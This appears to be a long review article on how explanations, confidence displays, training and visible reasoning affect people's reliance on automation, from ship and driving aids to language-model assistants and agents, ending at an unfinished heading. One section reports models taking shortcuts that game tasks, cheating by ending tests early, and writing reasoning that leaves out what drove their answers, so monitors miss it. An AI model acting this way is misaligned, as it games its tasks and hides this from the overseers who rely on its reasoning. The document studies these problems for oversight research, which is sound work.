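Both changes are in the direction a designer would want. However, the students still followed wrong advice almost as often as correct advice (68% compared with 72%), so they were poor at telling good advice from bad. If they turned the other way whenever they rejected advice, they chose the right direction in about 21 of the 32 encounters, compared with 28 if they had always followed Caskade.

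Pharmer and colleagues also give conflicting figures for compliance with advice to turn left in the earlier study: 63% in their introduction and 48% in their results. The two figures may cover different sets of encounters, but if 63% is the right one for comparison, compliance did not rise. They also report at first that greater compliance led to safer passages, but then say in the general discussion that the ships passed no further apart than in the earlier study.

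### Showing the aid's confidence

In the next experiment, 56 new students used a similar version of Caskade that made more mistakes. All received instructions about the three factors, and half also saw a confidence rating beside each recommendation. An encounter was hard if turning left and turning right would leave the ships about the same distance apart.

| Encounter | Recommendations to turn | Wrong | Confidence shown | Advice followed (both groups) |
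|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 0% | 75–80% | 81% |
| Medium | 11 | 27% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Hard | 12 | 41% | 65–69% | 64% |

Students who saw the ratings followed 76% of the correct advice, compared with 75% for the others. They also followed more of the wrong advice (61% compared with 51%) and trusted Caskade slightly less, but none of these differences was significant. A large effect on how often students followed wrong advice is still possible, because the published standard errors are compatible with anything from a fall of about 8 percentage points to a rise of about 26.

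The ratings gave students much less information than Caskade's record could have. Its error rate ranged from 0% to 41%, but the confidence shown varied by only 15 points. Students who saw 77% on an easy encounter could not tell that Caskade was always right in such cases, and the 67% shown on a hard encounter was too high. Students also received a score after every encounter, so they could learn that Caskade did worse when the choice was close.

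Even accurate ratings would have been of limited use, because advice that is 65% likely to be right is still worth following unless the operator has evidence of her own against it.

In the published results, the ships passed about 21 pixels apart when students rejected wrong advice and 56 to 58 pixels apart when they accepted it. Either these figures contain an error, or the advice counted as wrong often led to a safer passage. Until the researchers explain this, it is unclear whether following wrong advice in this experiment was a serious mistake.

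### Was instruction better than display?

The instructions seem to have worked, but the evidence is a comparison between two studies that also differed in other ways. Because a turn that breaks the rule can now lose a full point, Caskade recommends a left turn only when its advantage in distance and detour outweighs that penalty. Students may have accepted more left turns because those turns were more clearly the better choice. The researchers also included the rule in the students' scores, which changed what the students were trying to achieve.

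The confidence experiment compared instruction alone with instruction plus a display, so it could not show how the display would have worked without instruction, or whether the display was better than instruction. It also tested only one kind of display, with a narrow range of ratings.

A fair comparison would use the same aid throughout and give the same fact in different ways. One group would learn before the task that the aid often errs when the two turns are nearly equal. A second would see the same warning during each such encounter. A third would get both, and a fourth neither. Testing everyone again a month later would show whether the instruction still had an effect.

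### A display of reasons and a reminder to check

Other experiments have found benefits in displays that show more than a confidence rating. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose between unmanned vehicles with help from an aid that was right 75% of the time. Each student completed 100 missions with a simple display and 100 with a fuller one that showed how the aid had scored the vehicles on travel time, fuel and how easily others could spot them. Half the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned in training that these ratings meant 90% and 60%.

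With the fuller display, students accepted more good advice, decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the aid more. They did not reject more bad advice, although the display often contained the evidence they needed. For example, if the aid had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the chart of the aid's calculations.

The confidence labels had no overall effect. When the aid was labelled only somewhat confident, students rejected more bad advice but also more good advice, so the gain and the loss roughly cancelled out. A lower rating can be more useful when the advice it marks is usually wrong. In McGuirl and Sarter's 2006 experiment on aircraft icing, the aid was right only 25% of the time when its confidence was low, and pilots who saw its changing confidence were less likely to follow bad advice.

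The students had watched a presentation about each display before using it, so the benefit of the fuller display may have depended on teaching. The result therefore does not clearly show that display works better than instruction.

*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) reports an experiment that combined more and less transparent displays with feedback on trust. Participants whose trust did not match the aid's performance received feedback with instructions to take their time and check the display carefully. The more transparent display improved decisions, speed, workload, trust and usability. The feedback did not improve decisions, either by itself or by helping people use the display better.

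A reminder to check gives an operator no new information to check against. If she has misunderstood the chart, she can study it for longer and still miss the error. An operator who already examines the chart carefully has little to gain from taking longer.

However, *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) reports an experiment in which a warning about reliance did change behaviour. Participants guided a simulated drone along a road and chose whether to check each point for potholes themselves or leave it to the drone. They knew beforehand that the weather could affect the drone's reliability, and an indicator displayed it throughout. When a thunderstorm began, the drone's accuracy fell from 90% to 50%, while people who inspected the road themselves were right about 86% of the time.

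Despite the instruction and the indicator, people who received no warning hardly changed their behaviour. They inspected 15% of points themselves in good weather and 22% in bad weather, a difference that was not significant. Other participants received a warning after they had relied on the drone too much. The most effective warning was the message "This choice might not be a good idea." People in that group increased their own inspections from 17% to 63%. They also told potholes from clear road significantly better than people who received no warning, though the groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy.

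The two kinds of feedback probably had different effects because the drone's operator had a clear alternative, which was to press the other button and do a job she was good at. In the vehicle task, rejecting the advice helped only if the operator could work out that it was wrong.

The warning program in the drone experiment also had an advantage it might lack outside the laboratory, because the researchers had set the drone's accuracy themselves and designed the photographs so that people would do better in bad weather. A real program would have to estimate both accuracies before it could warn someone that she was relying on automation too much. The results also warrant caution because the researchers excluded 78 of the 194 participants for not inspecting enough points, which left groups of 18 to 29 people.

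### What drivers learn from a description

Driver assistance offers a more direct test of what people learn from instruction. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a chosen speed and slows it to maintain a distance from the vehicle ahead. Its sensors cannot handle every situation, so the driver has to know when to take over.

In *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave each of 51 people one of three descriptions of the same system. One was correct, one left out the system's problems, and one included problems that did not occur. Each person then drove with the system in a simulator three times over six weeks.

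Trust rose steadily among people with the correct description. It also rose among those who had read about problems that never occurred, though it started lower. Among people who had not read about the real problems, trust fell and did not recover. This supports Lee and See's view that people can tolerate a fault they know about beforehand. It also shows why making a system look perfect in its description is a poor way to build lasting trust.

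As people in all three groups used the system, they moved towards the correct mental model, but they tended to forget problems they did not encounter. This helped those who had read about imaginary problems, but it could also make a driver forget a real limitation that she rarely encounters.

In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues had 15 people read the owner's manual and then drive a car with adaptive cruise control on real roads ten times over two months. Their trust grew quickly at first and then more slowly, following a power law, and levelled off after about five drives. Drivers tended to forget limitations they had read about but not experienced.

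High trust and fading knowledge are dangerous together, because knowledge seems to be what helps in an emergency. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) studied how drivers responded when the system failed. Drivers' mental models influenced how they reacted, but their trust did not.

The AAA Foundation's *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (2022) followed new owners of cars with adaptive cruise control for six months. Their understanding of the system improved, but most still knew less than thoroughly trained participants in earlier research. Ordinary driving does not teach owners about failures they never encounter, and months of smooth driving may persuade them that such failures cannot happen.

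### Manuals, tutorials and lessons in the car

The form of instruction affects what people learn. In *User Education in Automated Driving*, Forster, Hergeth and colleagues (2019) found that an owner's manual and an interactive tutorial both helped people understand and operate an automated driving system. This is evidence that reading a manual can work, at least when an experimenter makes sure people read it, but many car owners presumably never open theirs.

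*Is text-based user manual enough?* (Chen, Guo and Ebnali, 2023) compared a written guide, a video and an interactive guide. People who read the written guide scored lower than both other groups on strategic knowledge and lower than the video group on procedures. The interactive guide improved how people took back control of the car. A good score on a written test may not be enough to ensure that drivers act correctly, so designers should let them practise the action.

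In a doctoral thesis, Feinauer tested instruction with game-like elements on 65 people in a driving simulator. The instruction increased their motivation to learn, improved their mental models and helped them rely on the automation more appropriately. Motivation matters because drivers, unlike pilots, can usually skip training and still be allowed to use the system.

*First encounters with the automated vehicle* describes a tutorial that guides people through their first drive with partial and conditional automation. Thirty-two people tried it in a simulator. The tutorial would be hard to classify as either training or display, because it gives drivers instruction, but gives it through the car while they can see the function at work.

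### Explanations while the car is moving

In *Why did my car just do that?* (2015), Koo, Kwac and colleagues studied explanations of a single action, automatic braking. Just before the car braked, some drivers in a simulator heard what it was about to do ("The car is braking"), some heard the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), and some heard both.

Drivers drove poorly when the message described only the action. They preferred hearing only the reason, and drove better with it. They drove most safely when they heard both, but this also increased their negative feelings. A manufacturer that chose the message drivers preferred would have missed the safest one, much as the convoy's designers would have rejected their best display if they had relied on a questionnaire.

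The driver can feel the car braking, so a message about the braking adds little. A message about the obstacle is more useful because it affects what she should do next, such as whether to steer. It has to come while she is driving, since training couldn't have told her that an obstacle would be there. But she could have learned in training that the car brakes for only some obstacles, which a message about one obstacle wouldn't convey.

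A false in-car explanation, such as "obstacle ahead" on an empty road, could also lead a driver to brake or swerve unnecessarily.

### Practising with failures

Telling operators that an aid can fail may have less effect than letting them see it fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* with 24 people, who operated a simulated life-support system with an aid for diagnosing faults. During training, half of them were only told that the aid might make mistakes, while the other half encountered some wrong diagnoses and had to deal with them.

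The researchers measured complacency by comparing the information participants looked up with the information they needed to verify each diagnosis. Practice with failures reduced complacency, as participants who had experienced them checked significantly more, but they still did not check everything they needed. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, participants who followed it had tended to check less.

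Both groups here used the same aid and knew that it could fail, so this is stronger evidence for a particular kind of training than the ship experiment is for instruction. It also fits the flight-simulator experiment in which people caught more of the malfunctions that the automation missed when its reliability kept changing. In both cases, people had seen for themselves that the automation needed checking.

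Trainers have to choose which failures to show and how often. An operator who sees three failures in ten training trials may reject good advice from a system that fails once in a thousand uses. If she sees only one type of failure, she may learn to check for that type and overlook others. She also needs to know the real failure rate, so that she treats the exercises as practice in recognising errors rather than as a sample of the system's performance.

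### A wrong mental model or a missing fact

In *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, Mauro finds that pilots are surprised mainly because they either have an inadequate mental model of the automation or lack information about its current state. Identifying which cause applies is a better way to choose between training and display than asking which is generally superior. In his view, pilots don't need to know the engineering in detail, but they do need to know how the automation gets its information, what it controls and what targets it is pursuing.

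Teaching is the natural way to correct an operator's wrong mental model, and a display is the natural way to supply missing information about the current situation. Lyons made a similar recommendation for robots.

| What goes wrong | What would help |
|---|---|
| A driver thinks cruise control will always brake for a stationary car | Teaching, ideally with a demonstration |
| A driver does not know whether cruise control is on | A clear indicator |
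| A drone operator knows that storms affect the drone but keeps relying on it during one | A timely warning |
| A convoy operator sees the age of a report but does not know how to use it | Teaching her to interpret the display |

The wrong remedy can fail or make things worse. A driver who expects the car to brake may take a bright "active" symbol as confirmation that it will. Another lesson about the system's sensors does not help a driver who has forgotten whether the system is on.

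Most real decisions require both kinds of knowledge. Mauro points out that a pilot has to keep updating her mental model, which means knowing where to look, paying attention, interpreting what she sees and connecting it with what she has learned. A pilot who had heard of MCAS would still have had to recognise that it was moving the trim.

A display takes some attention whenever the operator looks at it, while training takes time in advance and is then gradually forgotten. Suppose that every six months, half of the drivers who still remember a limitation they have not encountered forget it. Only about 6% of those who learned it will remember it after two years, which may be when they first need it. A warning at that moment does not depend on their memory.

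A cruise-control system cannot alert the driver to a stopped lorry that its sensor fails to register. Drivers have to learn about such limitations beforehand, and because they may rarely encounter them, they need reminders or practice. A display is better suited to limitations that the system can detect, such as a dirty sensor or a speed outside its working range.

### Explaining before or after the task

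If operators are too busy to read explanations during a task, designers can present some of the information before or after it. Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships*, propose spreading the information over initial training, a briefing before each mission, the mission itself and a review afterwards, partly because an overloaded operator is less able to learn how the automation works.

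They apply this to a US Air Force system for defending against small drones. The system ranks possible responses and can sometimes act without approval, which can confuse operators who do not know when it may do so. Training could cover the system's purpose and design, and a briefing could then explain the rules it will follow that day. During the mission, operators could choose how much explanation to see. A review could then explain what the system did at each point and why.

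An operator who knows a drone's plan can learn much more from a short message. Suppose the drone will search an area for an hour, then watch a target if it has found one and return if it has not. If the operator knows this, the word "watching" tells her that the drone has found a target. If she didn't know the plan, she would need a longer message to learn this.

Barber and colleagues propose a plan and a way to test it but report no results. There is good evidence that reviews help human teams. In a 2013 meta-analysis of 46 samples and 2,136 people, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found that debriefings improved performance by about 25% on average. But an automated system may not be able to reconstruct its reasoning as reliably as a colleague can when questioned.

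It is also uncertain whether operators are too busy for explanations. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to choose an unmanned vehicle. The more transparent display made decisions more accurate overall without increasing workload, though it mainly helped people accept good advice. However, these people had only one task, and the argument for moving explanations is stronger for operators like the military aviators, who had four.

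Moving an explanation to a briefing or review works only for information that will still be true when the operator needs it. A convoy operator can learn from a briefing how quickly fog reports go out of date, but not that the fog ahead cleared ten minutes ago. A review can correct her mental model before the next mission, but it comes too late for the decision she has just made. If the automation has not run into one of its known limitations for months, the review or the next briefing is also a good time to remind her what that failure looks like.

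## Language-model assistants: explanations, stated confidence and visible reasoning

The instructions for the ship aid described the calculation it actually used, but a language model generates its explanation the same way it generates its answer, by producing likely text. The explanation can persuade a user without describing how the model reached the answer or showing that the answer is right.

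Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, half of them correctly. A user decides which answers to accept, first without explanations and then with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 50) | 30 | 40 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 50) | 25 | 35 |

With explanations, she accepts 75 answers instead of 55, and she would probably report more trust. But she still judges 55 of the 100 answers correctly, because she accepts ten more right answers and ten more wrong ones. As with the soldier-detection aid, relying on the assistant more would improve her results if it were right often enough, but would not make her better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Studies of these assistants therefore need to report stated trust, acceptance of right answers and acceptance of wrong answers separately.

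### Explanations and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, participants read a response from an assistant called Theta and then gave their own answer. The researchers had prepared the responses so that half were wrong. Some contained only an answer, while others added a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both.

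| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Confidence when Theta was right (1–7) | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.55 | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.26 | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.50 | 5.43 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.83 | 5.61 |

Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but the researchers do not report a significant difference between the two increases. People who saw only an answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. The confidence ratings measure trust only roughly, because participants rated their confidence in their own final answers, which could differ from Theta's.

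Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer. Responses with an explanation but no sources averaged 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. The researchers had generated the explanations by telling ChatGPT which answer to defend.

Sources had a more useful effect, raising acceptance of right answers by about 6 percentage points and lowering acceptance of wrong ones by 10. When the response also included an explanation, most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers disappeared.

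Which format is best depends on how often the assistant is right. If people behaved as they did in the experiment, sources alone would lead to more correct final answers than sources with an explanation only when the assistant was right less than about 57% of the time. With an assistant that was right 90% of the time, people would answer 74% of questions correctly with sources and an explanation, and 69% with sources alone. They would answer 90% correctly by always agreeing with it. Theta was far less accurate than current assistants, so the experiment is better evidence of how people respond to an error than of which format helps most overall.

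### Giving users something to check

Users may still be able to reject errors if a response gives them something to check. The results for sources and contradictions both support this. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, put the share at just under half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent (p = 0.002).

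Kim and colleagues did not vary the contradictions independently of the questions, so the answers to those three questions may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether contradictions would also make people reject right answers. Users may also lose this clue as models improve, because a model can write more consistent explanations and still be wrong.

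Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a source, compared with 24.2% if they had sources but did not open them. Part of that difference may come from more careful people opening more links.

The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues cite other research in which search assistants often made statements that the sources they cited did not support. Several participants wrote that links alone made an answer more credible, so a list of poor sources could lead people to accept more wrong answers, just as a fluent explanation can.

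### Longer explanations and statements of doubt

A model's answer can also include a statement of confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was correct. Each person saw 40 multiple-choice or trivia questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, all of which newer models have since overtaken. The researchers also calculated each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

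The researchers measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones by pairing a right answer with a wrong one and counting how often the right one was rated more likely to be correct. Guessing would give 50%. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60%, while the models' internal confidence scored 75% to 78%. The internal confidence therefore contained information about likely errors that was left out of the explanations.

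In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how much confidence they expressed. Some responses were a single sentence, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]," while the long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer, but not better at spotting errors. People scored 54% on the paired comparison with long explanations and 57% with only the statement of confidence, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

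Because the statements of confidence had a strong effect, the researchers looked at what would happen if those statements matched the model's internal confidence. They simulated this by keeping only the estimates participants made when the wording happened to match. In this subset, the estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate.

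The reason is probably that doubtful advice can still be the best available, which also limited the ship aid's confidence ratings. If a model gives option A a 40% chance of being right and the other three options 20% each, A is still the best choice for someone who knows nothing about the subject. Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

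Outside an experiment, users who learn that an answer is doubtful often have a better alternative, as the drone operators did. They can look the answer up, ask a colleague or postpone the decision. The benefit of well-matched wording still needs a direct test, because people who regularly see statements of doubt may respond differently from people who see a few in one session.

### Reading the model's reasoning

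Many newer models write out a passage of reasoning before they answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether reading it helps people who can't easily solve the problem themselves. They divided 125 high-school graduates into five groups of 25. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

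| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

People who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones, so these figures don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that visible reasoning makes people accept more answers whether or not they are correct. The claim fits the one-sided argument better, since people who saw that accepted more right and wrong answers, though the increase was much smaller for wrong ones.

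Palod and colleagues favour giving arguments for and against an answer, which produced the lowest acceptance of wrong answers. The idea is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements and is given without a significance test. If the judgements were independent, the fall in acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 46.9% would be only about one standard error. The rise in acceptance of right answers with full reasoning would be about 2.2 standard errors.

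Participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the reasoning passages. Yet a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided arguments after R1 had answered, so it had no record of how R1 did so.

When people found the reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they did not, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Finding the reasoning helpful was therefore a poor guide to whether the answer was right. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports a similar pattern when the reasoning contained errors. Readers' trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, and those who missed an error often reported high trust.

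### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what produced the answer. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine thought its responses were at least partly an account of how it had reached its answers. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected that idea.

An explanation can contain a good argument even if it is unfaithful, meaning that its stated reasons are not the ones the model used. A user who wants to know how many South Americans live in Brazil needs correct population figures, and it hardly matters whether the model used them. Faithfulness matters when she wants to predict the model's next mistake. Unfaithful explanations will give her a wrong idea of how the model works, and reading more of them could make that worse.

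Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a test of faithfulness in which researchers slipped hints about the answer into their questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). In the other cases, a user who read the reasoning would have seen no sign that the hint had changed the answer.

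Training can make such omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google where a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts (ways of getting a good score without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the course of training, while words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

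Someone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have thought that shortcuts had fallen by more than half. If they actually rose by 26%, from 100 to 126, the number of unmentioned shortcuts rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. This was a small run and not part of any model Google released, so the percentages don't describe what Gemini users see.

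For users, a mention of a shortcut is much better evidence than the lack of a mention. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in one solution out of ten, and its reasoning never mentions one that it did not take. If 11.2% of shortcuts go unmentioned, about 1.2% of the solutions with clean-looking reasoning contain a hidden shortcut. If 36.4% go unmentioned, about 3.9% do. Reading the reasoning still helps, since the risk without it is 10%, but if the unmentioned share rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, a user who relies on the reasoning could miss about three times as many shortcuts without noticing any change.

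Reasoning can also be very useful to people who monitor models. Naru News describes OpenAI research from 2025 in which a monitoring program looked for cases where a model cheated by ending its tests early. It caught 60% of them from the model's actions alone and 95% when it could also read the reasoning. Google's example is a reason to avoid penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, so that this evidence stays available.

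That evidence may weaken anyway. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Ordinary users also see less of the reasoning than monitors do. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary of it, and a summary can leave out a shortcut that the full text mentions.

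### Different answers to the same question

Language models are also less predictable than most of the automation operators have supervised. They generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and a small change in wording or a challenge from the user can also change the answer. Users therefore can't assume that a model will repeat a mistake or a correct answer, whereas operators could learn to correct for the pasteurisation pump's constant error.

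However, this variation gives users a way to look for errors. A developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) runs the same prompt on two systems and trusts the result more if they agree. If each system is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of questions, and 94% of those shared answers are right. If they always make the same errors, they agree every time but are still right only 80% of the time. Models that learned from similar text probably share many errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent, but users still have a clear reason to check when the answers differ.

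### Supervising an agent's work

Language models increasingly work as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks such as writing a program. The user then has to review the finished work and perhaps a long record of how the agent did it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a hidden defect. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects. Some made only general checks that could not have exposed the problem, and some found evidence of a defect but misread it.

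*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a computer. The existing display listed the agent's steps and summarised them along the way, but people using it missed small errors with important effects. The researchers then designed an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Saving time is a benefit, but the added confidence could be harmful if it leads people to check less on the next task.

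The design should have helped, because a stated assumption gives the user something specific to check. It may have failed because the user still had to know whether the assumption was right. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* tended to trust agents most in areas they themselves did not know. One had released a feature in the programming language Go, which he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, and to him they "looked legit".

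Reviewers also get tired. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a study of four software engineers who became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of what their assistant had produced. A short report would save reviewers effort, but the assistant writes that too, so the report may leave out the step that went wrong.

Running the program gives a reviewer evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's account, much as the commander's messages did for the convoy operators. But if the agent also wrote the tests, they may contain the same mistake as the program. An agent that wrongly assumes all prices are in dollars could write a program that ignores currency and a test that uses only dollar prices, and the program would pass. The reviewer could expose the error by testing one price in euros, even if she had never read the agent's explanation.

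## What the studies show when they are combined

Most experiments on transparency are small and their results conflict, so several researchers have pooled them in meta-analyses. They convert each result to a common scale, usually Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If trust ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and a fuller display raises the average by 10, *d* is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

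The pooled studies suggest that explanations raise trust ratings somewhat. Researchers disagree about whether transparency improves performance, and a pooled average can't show whether adding more transparency eventually does harm.

### Two meta-analyses that disagree

In *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. According to Pharmer and colleagues, who include Wickens, transparency also increased reliance and situation awareness.

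In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, a summary of her doctoral work, the engineer Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi reports a less encouraging result. She could not conclude from ten studies that transparency improves task performance on average. Her talk slides, *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (2023), give the details.

The two analyses drew on different studies. Rajabiyazdi counts 81 studies in Sargent's review and writes that the review did not specify how the conditions it compared were chosen. She accepted only randomised trials in which people faced uncertainty and had something to lose, and the display disclosed information about the automation. That left 46 experiments, 30 of which measured task performance. Her analysis of ten experiments covered those that added one type of information to a display.

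Sargent and colleagues' definition of transparency also included displays of the raw data behind an aid's advice. Raw data can help people do the task even if they ignore the advice, as the thermal images could in the armour experiment. Counting these displays as transparency could therefore make explanations of the automation look more useful than they are.

The outcomes differed too. Sargent and colleagues reported accuracy and speed separately, whereas Rajabiyazdi grouped her results as task performance. A display that makes decisions more accurate but slower could show a clear benefit in accuracy in the first kind of analysis and little overall effect in the second.

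The statistical model can also change the result. Rajabiyazdi used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect varies from study to study. The alternative assumes that every study estimates the same effect. Suppose ten studies have an average *d* of 0.30, each with a standard error of 0.30. This table shows the 95% confidence interval for the average under different assumptions.

| Studies | Assumption | 95% interval |
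|---|---|---|
| 10 | One true effect | 0.11 to 0.49 |
| 10 | True effects vary, with a standard deviation of 0.5 | −0.06 to 0.66 |
| 81 | True effects vary, with a standard deviation of 0.5 | 0.17 to 0.43 |

The same ten studies would give a significant result under a fixed-effect model but not under a random-effects model. Random effects make more sense here because displays called "transparent" vary so much. An inconclusive result from ten varied studies is therefore compatible with a real benefit. But if the average benefit in those studies had been large, say 0.8, the interval would have run from 0.44 to 1.16, well above zero. So the small number of studies probably doesn't fully explain the inconclusive result, and the choice of studies also matters.

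Designers need to know the effect in their own system, which is harder to predict than the average effect. In the example with ten varied studies, the effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 1.3. Rajabiyazdi concludes that there is "little evidence that automation transparency is a generalizable principle".

### Counting results by type of task

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched 1,714 database records, kept 17 studies, and compared the direction of the results for different tasks. They did not average the results because the studies reported their statistics too inconsistently.

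In the six studies where people responded to an agent's proposals, transparency tended to improve their decisions without adding workload, and accuracy did not get worse in any of them. Results were also mostly favourable in the five studies where people supervised automation and could step in. The main exception was the nuclear crews who supervised an automated procedure. Results were unclear in the six studies where people only watched.

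This is useful evidence that the effect depends on what the operator has to do. But a count like this gives weak and strong results the same weight, and it counts a small study that misses a real effect as finding none. The researchers also excluded technical reports, and the six proposal tasks did not include the convoy task, in which operators accepted more bad advice when they saw the age of each report.

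### Explained advice compared with plain advice

The benefit of an explanation also depends on what researchers compare it with. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies of people who sorted cases into categories with help from artificial intelligence. People who received advice with an explanation did better than people who worked alone by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who received the same kind of advice without an explanation by only 0.09 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16).

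An effect of 0.52 would move an average performer to about the 70th percentile of the comparison group, and an effect of 0.09 to about the 54th. Most of the gain therefore came from the advice. A company that compared its explained system only with unaided staff could easily attribute that gain to the explanations.

Even 0.09 may be too high. In the studies with a low risk of bias, the extra benefit of explanations was 0.05 and not significant, while in those with a high risk it was 0.28. If weaker experiments on automation also produce inflated results, a broad collection like Sargent's would have a higher average than a strict one. But Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed the quality of the studies she included or the risk of publication bias, so her stricter selection rules don't guarantee better evidence.

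Haag's small average doesn't seem to come from large benefits in some studies cancelling out serious harm in others. When he removed five unusual results, the average was 0.10 and most of the variation between studies disappeared. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

### Pooled ratings of trust

Neither Rajabiyazdi nor van de Merwe and colleagues pooled results for trust. Schaefer and colleagues (2016) did so in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation*, which covered influences of every kind. The average effect across 30 studies was 0.48. In a separate set of 16 studies, features of the automation correlated more strongly with trust (0.41) than users' characteristics did (0.16). This is a reason to expect that design can change trust, but the averages cover far more than transparency.

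In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) found a statistically significant positive correlation across 90 studies between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. They describe the correlation as moderate and conclude that explainability contributes to trust but is not the main influence on it.

For two groups of equal size, even a correlation of 0.1, which researchers usually consider small, corresponds to a *d* of about 0.2. Haag's estimate for performance was 0.09. The two analyses cover different studies, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that explanations raise people's trust in a system more than they improve their decisions.

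### People who trust more do not reliably rely more

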